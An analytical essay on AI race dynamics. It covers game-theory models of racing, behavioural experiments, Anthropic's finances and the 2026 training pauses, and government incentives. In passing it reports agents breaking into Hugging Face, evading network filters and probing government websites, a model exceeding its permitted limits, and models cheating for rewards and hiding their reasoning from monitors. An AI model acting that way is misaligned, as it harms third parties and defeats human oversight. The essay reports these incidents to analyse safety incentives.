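Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about half (*α* = 0.4) and cuts its rival's by about a quarter (*β* = 0.3), and a firm doing safety research advances half as fast as one that races. Then the firms always race if the risk is below 5% a year, and could end up either racing or doing safety research if it is between 5% and 20%. If a firm doing safety research advanced 80% as fast as one that races, these limits would fall to 2% and 8%, because the firms would give up less growth by not racing.

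*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, sums up the usual defence of racing as "if we don't build it, then they will". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. That isn't true if a firm would want to slow down when it expected its rival to do the same. Both firms could still end up racing because neither expects the other to slow down, even though both would be richer if they slowed down together.

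Pacing also becomes harder the longer firms put it off. Systems that are already ahead of safety stay dangerous during a pause, so a leading firm whose systems are far ahead of safety would have to wait years while still exposed to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh find that such a firm may prefer to keep racing and hold its lead.

Secrecy gives a firm another reason to cheat. If rivals can see a model only when its developer deploys it, *L* years after building it, a firm that secretly races can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. The rival can't erase that lead by racing afterwards. With the earlier discount rate of 15% and risk of 6% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing survives only if the lag is under about eight months. At a risk of 10% a year, it would survive a lag of more than three years.

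Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published its system card. That lag is short, but it could become much longer if companies keep their best research models to themselves, as many AI researchers expect. An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside a developer, could shorten it by reporting progress before release.

Transparency makes the race safer in this model, while information makes it more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The difference comes from whether companies can respond to what they learn. Two companies with some understanding that both will go slowly each need to see whether the other is keeping to it, but without that understanding, news that a rival is close mostly gives them a reason to hurry.

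The model probably understates the problem with hidden work, because it leaves out any harm a system could do before its developer deploys it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still in an internal test. The model also counts only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Firms that cared about harm to others would find it easier to slow down.

### What a head start is worth

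Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up developers, using a model of three identical labs. The model starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A larger share gets the lab to the end point sooner but leaves less time for safety research, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three labs, whichever one caused it.

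Gan calculates how much less danger a lab would demand in exchange for one more month of delay. For *N* labs, the answer is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's chance of winning the market, and *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the total is 8.25% a month. It has three parts:

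- Impatience contributes 0.25%, because labs would rather have their money sooner. A rule that bound all the labs equally would leave only this part.
- Shared danger adds 0.5%. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so it wants three times as much safety in return for waiting.
- The contest for the market adds 7.5%. At this setting, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all of them are level.

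The differences in speed are large:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to complete | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, head start worth half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
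| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumed the figures in the row for three racing labs. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then chose *κ* so that the labs would race at that pace. The contest looks so important partly because he attributed to it whatever speed the other motives couldn't explain.

The importance of the reward for arriving early also depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes that reward first, 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If he first makes each lab count all the danger its own research creates, removing the reward accounts for only 39% of the difference. These figures fall to 69% and 20% when he assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes the labs race at the assumed pace. Gan cites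 surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger at 5 to 10%, though those weren't estimates for a fast race.

The 69-month figure also depends heavily on Gan's assumption that each lab's computing power doubles every six months, however little research it does. After 69 months a lab would have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start, which is how it could finish while using so little of it for research. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has lately grown 2.5x a year, well below the 4x he assumes. His model is more useful for comparing kinds of restraint than for predicting dates.

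One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to the level the common rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from all three slowing down.

More safety work doesn't remove the incentive to race either. When Gan modeled every lab spending 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs put all the rest into capability research, so the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, it would be 4%. He therefore expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to have little effect on speed, because it covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast companies go.

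In the model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if all of them published every finding immediately, because none could get ahead and each lab's research would raise the danger at every lab. But the model only considers catastrophes in which AI escapes control, so it leaves out people who would use published methods to build weapons. It also leaves out foreign rivals and the likelihood that labs would withhold some results. Distillation and theft also spread capabilities, but only after a delay, so the lab that develops them first still has an advantage.

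### More companies, and companies that wish nobody would win

In Gan's model, each lab has its own computing power, so adding a fourth lab increases the total number of chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among a varying number of firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger part of the pool goes to speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people) then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause disaster.

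They also find a critical number of firms, above which companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose that success is worth 10 to the winner, a disaster costs every company 20, and the chance of disaster is 40% whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so it would prefer that nobody build AGI. But a company that loses the race can expect −8, so if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, each company would prefer to win.

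Dziuda gives this explanation in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she works. It would explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. But they might also do this because they are overconfident in their own safety work or want rules that burden competitors, so their behaviour alone doesn't show that the model is right.

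In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few enough firms that success is worth having, extra resources can make disaster less likely because firms spend some of them on safety. Above that number, the effect reverses. Limiting computing power might therefore delay AGI but make a small group of firms less careful.

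The models differ on whether one company's slowing down would lead its rivals to slow down too. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly should lead its competitors to do the same, because they have less to fear from a cautious rival. In Gan's model, starting from an even race, a small slowdown by one of *N* labs leads the others to slow only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab keeps whether it wins or loses. With two labs this condition always holds, but with three the prize must be more than 3 times that amount, and with five more than 15 times. If the prize is below the threshold, the others speed up.

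### How people play the game

All these models assume that players calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people actually do. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies, and analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe work without knowing the other's choice. Safe work moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe work by 1.5. Unsafe work also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe work. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

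Anyone who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, a player who always chose Safe would travel 9 steps, and one who always chose Unsafe would travel 13.5. But winning takes only one Unsafe round, since 9.5 steps beat 9. The rules imply these expected scores for the first player:

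| Choices over nine rounds | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| First player Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| First player always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Even at the highest risk, a single Unsafe round raises the player's expected score from 59 to 99. The rival can reason the same way. If each plays Unsafe once, they are tied again, and either can get ahead with one more Unsafe round. If both continued this way to the end at 90% risk, each would fall from 59 points to 7.

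People chose Unsafe often in every group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a maximum risk of 90% would lead to fewer Unsafe choices than one of 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. They found neither effect. They found other patterns by searching the data afterwards, so a new experiment is needed to confirm those patterns.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more later.

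The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant in an analysis that left out first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the coefficients suggest that a lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. The experiment provides stronger evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that falling behind leads them to take risks.

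In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and versions with three to five players. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded quite differently to risk, to their rivals and to being ahead or behind. Adding players had no consistent effect.

Pham and colleagues checked whether the models could follow the game before interpreting their choices. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or relabelling the answers, could change how they played later. A model's Unsafe choice in this game might therefore reflect a mistake or the wording of the prompt, so it would be unwise to use such simulations to predict how companies, or AI systems that help run them, would behave.

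### What the games leave out

Every player in these games knows how dangerous it is to continue, but real developers disagree about that. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that put the yearly risk at 3% would race, while one that put it at 10% would be willing to slow down if its rival did. The second firm could therefore have nobody to cooperate with, even if it understood the situation perfectly. Companies would also have to agree on how far safety research had come, which nobody can measure on a single scale.

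The experiment is even further from the real decision. Its players had only a few points at stake and had no colleagues, investors or regulators. An AI catastrophe could hurt everyone, but in the game a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and the loser of the race was never at risk. These differences probably make the game a better guide to ordinary corner-cutting than to how people act when they might kill thousands.

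None of the models covers physical limits in much detail, though limits such as the supply of memory chips and grid connections cap a company's speed however close its rivals are. Governments may also be players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for example, treats the United States and China as the main rivals.

Competition can also reward caution. A bank choosing an AI agent to work inside its systems will care whether the agent might break into other computers, and may pay more for one that won't. If reliability helps decide who wins the market, a head start matters less. In Gan's model, halving how much a head start matters lengthens the race from 18 months to about 29 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

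Staff also have some power, because experienced researchers are scarce and those who leave over safety can take what they know to a rival. A company that ignores their concerns may lose part of the lead it was trying to protect. But people who want to work at the frontier may leave a company that falls behind.

Legal liability works more directly, because it makes a company pay for harm to others as well as its own lost profits. It works best for harms the company can afford to pay for. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion because it can't lose more than it is worth. Insurance or a required reserve could narrow that gap, though few insurers could cover damage on that scale.

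Customers and courts respond mostly to what they can see. A bank can test the product it buys, but it cannot check how quickly the supplier is developing a successor or how carefully its staff use an unreleased model. The commercial incentive for safety is therefore strongest after release and weakest during internal development, when a catastrophically dangerous model would first exist.

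## What slowing down costs a developer, and the pauses so far

These models use made-up profits for their companies, but some of Anthropic's real figures are now public. On 26 October 2026 it published the prospectus for its share offering, which describes its finances and risks to possible investors. The offering on 19 November raised $81 billion and was the largest on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model.

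### What a company loses by waiting

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. It reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is a rate of $67 billion a year. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was similar, at close to $70 billion, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios in September. Neither yearly rate is audited, and both assume that recent sales will continue for a year.

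Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage, and so its revenue. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as part of staying at the frontier, as Wang and Soni reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). A company that releases models more slowly should therefore expect to sell less.

Customers may react quickly when a company's models disappoint them. Anthropic's revenue grew about 2.5 times between the first quarter and the second, but only 45% in the third. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a weak run of models. People disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. But Astra came out only in September, and some people say demand is always weaker at that time of year, so the comparison is rough. Some of Anthropic's biggest customers could leave easily. Two that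 together provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025 had no long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

With revenue growing 45% a quarter, a delay that pushed back all of Anthropic's future growth by six weeks would cut each later quarter's revenue by about 16% (1 − 1.45^(−6/13)). In a quarter as large as the third quarter of 2026, that would be $2.6 billion. The cost could be smaller, because existing models keep selling and the company can release improved versions during the delay. It could also be larger if customers who leave for a rival never come back.

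The company also has to keep paying for its chips. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that customers pay Anthropic mostly by usage while many of its computing costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month from December. Six weeks of those payments would come to about $4.3 billion. But a company that delays a training run can still use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, so it wouldn't lose the whole sum.

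Anthropic can afford a delay of that length. It had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its share offering, and made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter. OpenAI is probably in a weaker position. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Those figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron made public, not from an official filing. With losses this large, OpenAI has to keep persuading investors to fund it, and it has put off its own share offering until next year.

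Shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to go faster. A single share controlled by its seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most questions, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But shareholders can still sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay its staff in shares.

Delaying research could hurt a developer more than delaying a product. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If so, keeping a new model away from Anthropic's researchers would slow the development of every later model. The company would therefore find it much easier to delay a release than to stop using a model internally.

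Other losses are harder to measure. Besides losing researchers, a company that falls behind may lose influence over the rules, because governments have less reason to consult a company far from the frontier. But a company can also lose influence by being cautious. CNA reports that the US Defense Department barred Anthropic as a supplier after the company refused to lift restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its models.

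### What it may gain

A company that takes precautions may avoid an incident that would have forced it to pause anyway. OpenAI had to pause some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and paused more after further incidents. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI this autumn by about as much as Anthropic chose to slow itself. If this one reader's impression is right, OpenAI lost about as much time as Anthropic and could not choose when.

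Waiting may also reduce a company's legal bills. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than it could get insurance to cover, according to a Wall Street Journal report that IBTimes Australia cites. Smaller failures are expensive too. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says a failure could hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers.

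Anthropic told investors that it believes the market will reward safe and trustworthy AI, but that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Wang and Soni. The company may think more safety research would be useless, or that other research pays better, but the figure isn't a sign that it expects to win the market through safety.

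The losses from waiting also appear sooner and more clearly than the benefits. A manager can see that sales fell after a delay, but not that the delay prevented an accident. Preventing an accident that would have harmed the whole industry, for instance by bringing in strict regulation, also benefits rivals that took no precautions.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to lower the safeguards it requires for a danger if another developer releases a High or Critical system for the same danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

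The argument for this clause is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if an attacker can get the same help, such as designing a pathogen, from a rival's model. But a second careless system can still add to the danger, because it may be cheaper, easier to use or better at some part of the work. The last condition is also easy to meet if the rival has no safeguards, since almost any precaution would then be stronger. And OpenAI itself decides whether the overall risk would increase, and it would gain customers by deciding that it wouldn't.

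Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect and removed the company's promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic replaced the promise with goals it calls ambitious but nonbinding, and promised regular risk reports, some with outside review. The company also presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

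Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That could excuse it from pausing most of the time, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

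Anthropic had dropped a promise before. In 2023 it said it would define the safeguards for each level of danger before building models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without fully doing so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from 2024. Companies have good reasons to revise rules they wrote before they knew what the models would be like. But if they can revise a rule whenever it becomes burdensome, rivals can't rely on it when deciding whether to slow down themselves.

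Anthropic's staff got their first version of Mythos Preview on the day the company dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic then kept the model from general release for months. So a company can hold back without having promised to, but its rivals and the public can't know in advance whether it will.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first. They also decided to build frontier models, partly because some safety research requires advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described an early example: Anthropic's researchers tried to build a version of Claude that secretly pursued its own goal, to see whether ordinary training would remove the deception. The result might differ between weak and strong models.

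Dario Amodei now puts more weight on influencing other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which good practices spread because they help a company compete. When a researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of a precaution it has adopted, Amodei asks the researcher to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies become much more interested in the precaution. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

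There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic published the first policy of its kind in 2023, and other leading developers then wrote their own. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI said it would do the same, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But copying a policy takes little effort, and OpenAI might have made its promise anyway because it was already under pressure after the Hugging Face incident. Neither case shows that a rival would copy a measure that would delay it by months.

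Amodei admits that there is a "real tension" in his strategy, because a company has more influence on safety when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Rivals learn from the leader's results and work harder to catch up, and investors put more money into the industry. He adds in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still get others to improve their safety, though its influence is weaker. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues from this point that if Anthropic could set an example from second place, it doesn't need to push the frontier forward. He also argues that Anthropic draws others into a race for capability as well as one for safety, which is a bad trade if its own safety standard is far too low.

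Others object that a careful company makes building AI look acceptable. Albergotti's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, as saying of Anthropic that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

RogerDearnaley illustrates the disagreement with an example in which things go well with 80% probability if a careful company builds the most powerful AI quickly, and with 60% probability if any of its rivals does. The careful company has a probability *w* of getting there first. The chance that things go well is 60% if it drops out and 60% plus 20% × *w* if it stays, so staying always looks better.

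The example leaves out the effects that Amodei and his critics disagree about. Let *y* be how much safer the company's example makes its rivals, and *x* how much its presence lowers everyone's chances by speeding up the race. Staying is then better only if

0.2*w* + (1 − *w*)*y* > *x*

With a one-in-three chance of winning and no influence on its rivals, the company should stay in the race only if its presence lowers everyone's chances of a safe outcome by less than about 7 percentage points. If its example made rivals 5 points safer, the limit would rise to 10 points. Nobody has measured either effect, and both could easily be this size.

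The larger problem is that any company can see itself as the careful one and make the same calculation. Another commenter, Afterimage, expects Amodei to put the chance of disaster very low, possibly under 1%, if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first with him in charge. If every chief executive believes something similar about their own company, none will stop, even though most must be wrong about being the safest.

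### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped or delayed some of their work this year. These are the main cases.

| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | What continued | Length | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from February | Mythos Preview's ability to hack software | General release | Use by staff | About four months | "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months |
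| Anthropic, summer | Its models broke into real systems during tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Other training | Several weeks | None known |
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment, and its largest planned frontier run | Work on Astra that met stricter controls | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | None known |
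| OpenAI, September | Agents got round internet restrictions and probed government websites | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | No end date announced | None known |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its permitted limits in tests | A public release planned for October | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended | None known |
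| Anthropic, from November | A stricter standard for training new models, with no incident behind it | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research and product releases | At least six weeks | A "very substantial" delay in a close race |

Amodei himself estimated the cost of the Mythos delay in an October post on X, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June. Staff could use it throughout, so Anthropic's own research benefited while outsiders waited. Tech Trenches adds that an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

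On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and some reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, over the summer. Nolan, in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), describes this as a pause of several weeks in the training of unreleased models. That sounds broader than Anthropic's account in the prospectus, where it reports suspending "certain" evaluations and pausing higher-risk environments.

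OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, and its *Path to Astra* says the company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days later. So the Hugging Face attack delayed some of OpenAI's training but didn't stop the company from releasing its most capable model within eight weeks.

Reports differ about what caused the September pause. The Press Trust of India, quoting OpenAI's account, traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both may have contributed. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

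A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI was holding back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations. This is a clearer case of a company giving up sales than the others, because a finished model earns nothing until customers can use it. But holding back a model doesn't make it safe for the company's own staff to use, as an Anthropic spokesperson later said of Anthropic's unreleased models.

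Amodei announced the most recent delay on 30 November. Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment before training its next generation of models, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January. He said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. He also said Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research.

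Only pauses in training can delay when a more dangerous model first exists, and most of these were short. Three of the six pauses followed incidents in which a developer's own models did something it hadn't authorised. Anthropic's latest delay is unusual because it affects pretraining and the company chose it without an incident. If Anthropic really did slow down, this is the best evidence so far that a developer will slow itself down.

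### Did Anthropic really slow down?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. The announced dates are also vague, since a move from November to January could mean a delay of anywhere from just under five weeks to 13 weeks. Anthropic says the delay is at least six weeks, but outsiders can't verify this.

The prospectus makes the claim more believable. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying the pretraining of a new model by more than a month, mainly to protect its weights from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also warned them that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A company can face legal claims over a false statement in a prospectus, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved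 something. But Anthropic could have moved a planned date without losing any useful research time.

Archimedes, a commenter on the LessWrong post, suggests how. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be using its chips for post-training, as it would have done anyway. METR's investigation makes this more plausible, because it found that Anthropic had finished training three new models between July and October. Smaller-scale research also continued. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in his notes that this will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

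Critics also note that Anthropic kept releasing products. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace, and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. A company can sell models it has already trained while waiting to train the next, so these releases don't show that the delay is fake. But they do mean the delay hasn't yet cost Anthropic much revenue. That loss would come months later, when the next model would otherwise have been ready.

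Anthropic's share price doesn't show what the delay cost the company either. The shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, but the prospectus had already disclosed the delay, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its indexes.

Defenders of the company point to how it used the time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, to work on alignment, security and monitoring. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

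These moves are harder to fake than a date, because the people involved know whether they happened. Jacob Young, another of the LessWrong commenters, thinks someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead. But the scale is modest, since 100 people are about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, though a larger share of its researchers. Better security also helps the business as well as safety, because it stops rivals from stealing the model.

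The share of computing power that goes to safety research would be a better test. If it stays near July's 6% after these transfers, the new safety staff will have had few extra chips to work with. If it rises substantially, Anthropic will have given up computing power it could have used to go faster.

Of Anthropic's claims to have given up a lead, Amodei's claim about Mythos is the strongest. The model was far above the earlier trend in the spring, and the company could have sold access to it widely. Holding it back for about four months probably cost a lot of money. But this kind of restraint also set back Anthropic's research the least, because staff still had the model while rivals had fewer chances to study or copy it.

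### Pressure from employees

Many researchers joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety, so the company has particular reason to worry about losing them over the issue. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post about the company, argues that Anthropic is under strong pressure to appear to follow its staff's values because it wants to retain staff, but that it is unclear what it would do "when it matters most".

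The open letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, was the largest public effort by employees. It later reached 1,224 signatures, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so signing didn't commit their employers to anything. That may explain why chief scientists and a chief executive signed.

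Critics said the signatories wanted rules that would protect their own companies, were naive about China, and were asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The last complaint applies better to executives than to ordinary staff, who can't halt a training run. It also doesn't account for the possibility that an employee could reasonably support all the companies stopping together but think it pointless for one to stop alone.

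Some employees have left instead. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic this year because of its reputation for safety and resigned in September. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving ahead. His view fits Anthropic's statement in its prospectus that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive researchers and safety.

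On November 24, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared their unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two main worries, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat to earn rewards, and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning, sometimes by giving explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. Some staff wanted all new training to stop, while others thought the companies could fix the problem. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

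Outsiders can't check these accounts or tell how many employees share the fears, and those who talk to a reporter may be the most worried. But Axios had enough sources that they are unlikely to be just a few unhappy people, and the companies did not dismiss the concern in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

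The Axios report can't have caused Anthropic's training delay. Anthropic announced the delay six days after the report, but it was already in the October prospectus. Earlier pressure inside the company might have contributed, and so might the wish to protect its weights from theft, which would have made sense even without employee discontent.

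## What governments gain and lose by slowing AI

A government, unlike a company, can make every developer in its territory slow down at the same time. In Gan's model, a rule that bound every lab did far more to prevent a catastrophe than one lab slowing down alone. But governments also have rivals, and they benefit from AI in ways that make them reluctant to slow it.

### What a state has at stake

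Better AI could strengthen a state's armed forces. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, warned Congress that selling China advanced Nvidia chips would help it with nuclear weapons design, cyber warfare, autonomous drones and surveillance, as Esposito and Sergi (2026) report in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*. Fear of a rival can be a stronger motive than ambition. A government that thinks AI has only a one-in-ten chance of deciding future wars may still pay for it, because without it the country could lose those wars.

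Slowing down would also cost a government money. The US taxes the profits of its developers and chipmakers. Under rules from January 2026, it also charges 25% on every shipment to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. A 25% charge on that amount would raise $12.5 billion, but the US caps how many H200s can be sold to China, and China has bought few of them.

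Job losses are more of a reason for caution. If AI replaces workers, the government loses income tax and has to spend more on supporting them. A country with large AI companies can recover some of this money by taxing their profits, but a country that buys its AI from abroad can't as easily. That may partly explain why many European governments want stricter limits than the US government does.

Governments also suffer from accidents and misuse. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told MPs on 30 November that a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have involved AI tools. Investigators haven't established who was responsible. He said Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping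 Point'* (2026). Some of the increase may be because organisations have become better at noticing AI. The Australian government said an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Slowing its own developers does little to protect a country from models built in other countries.

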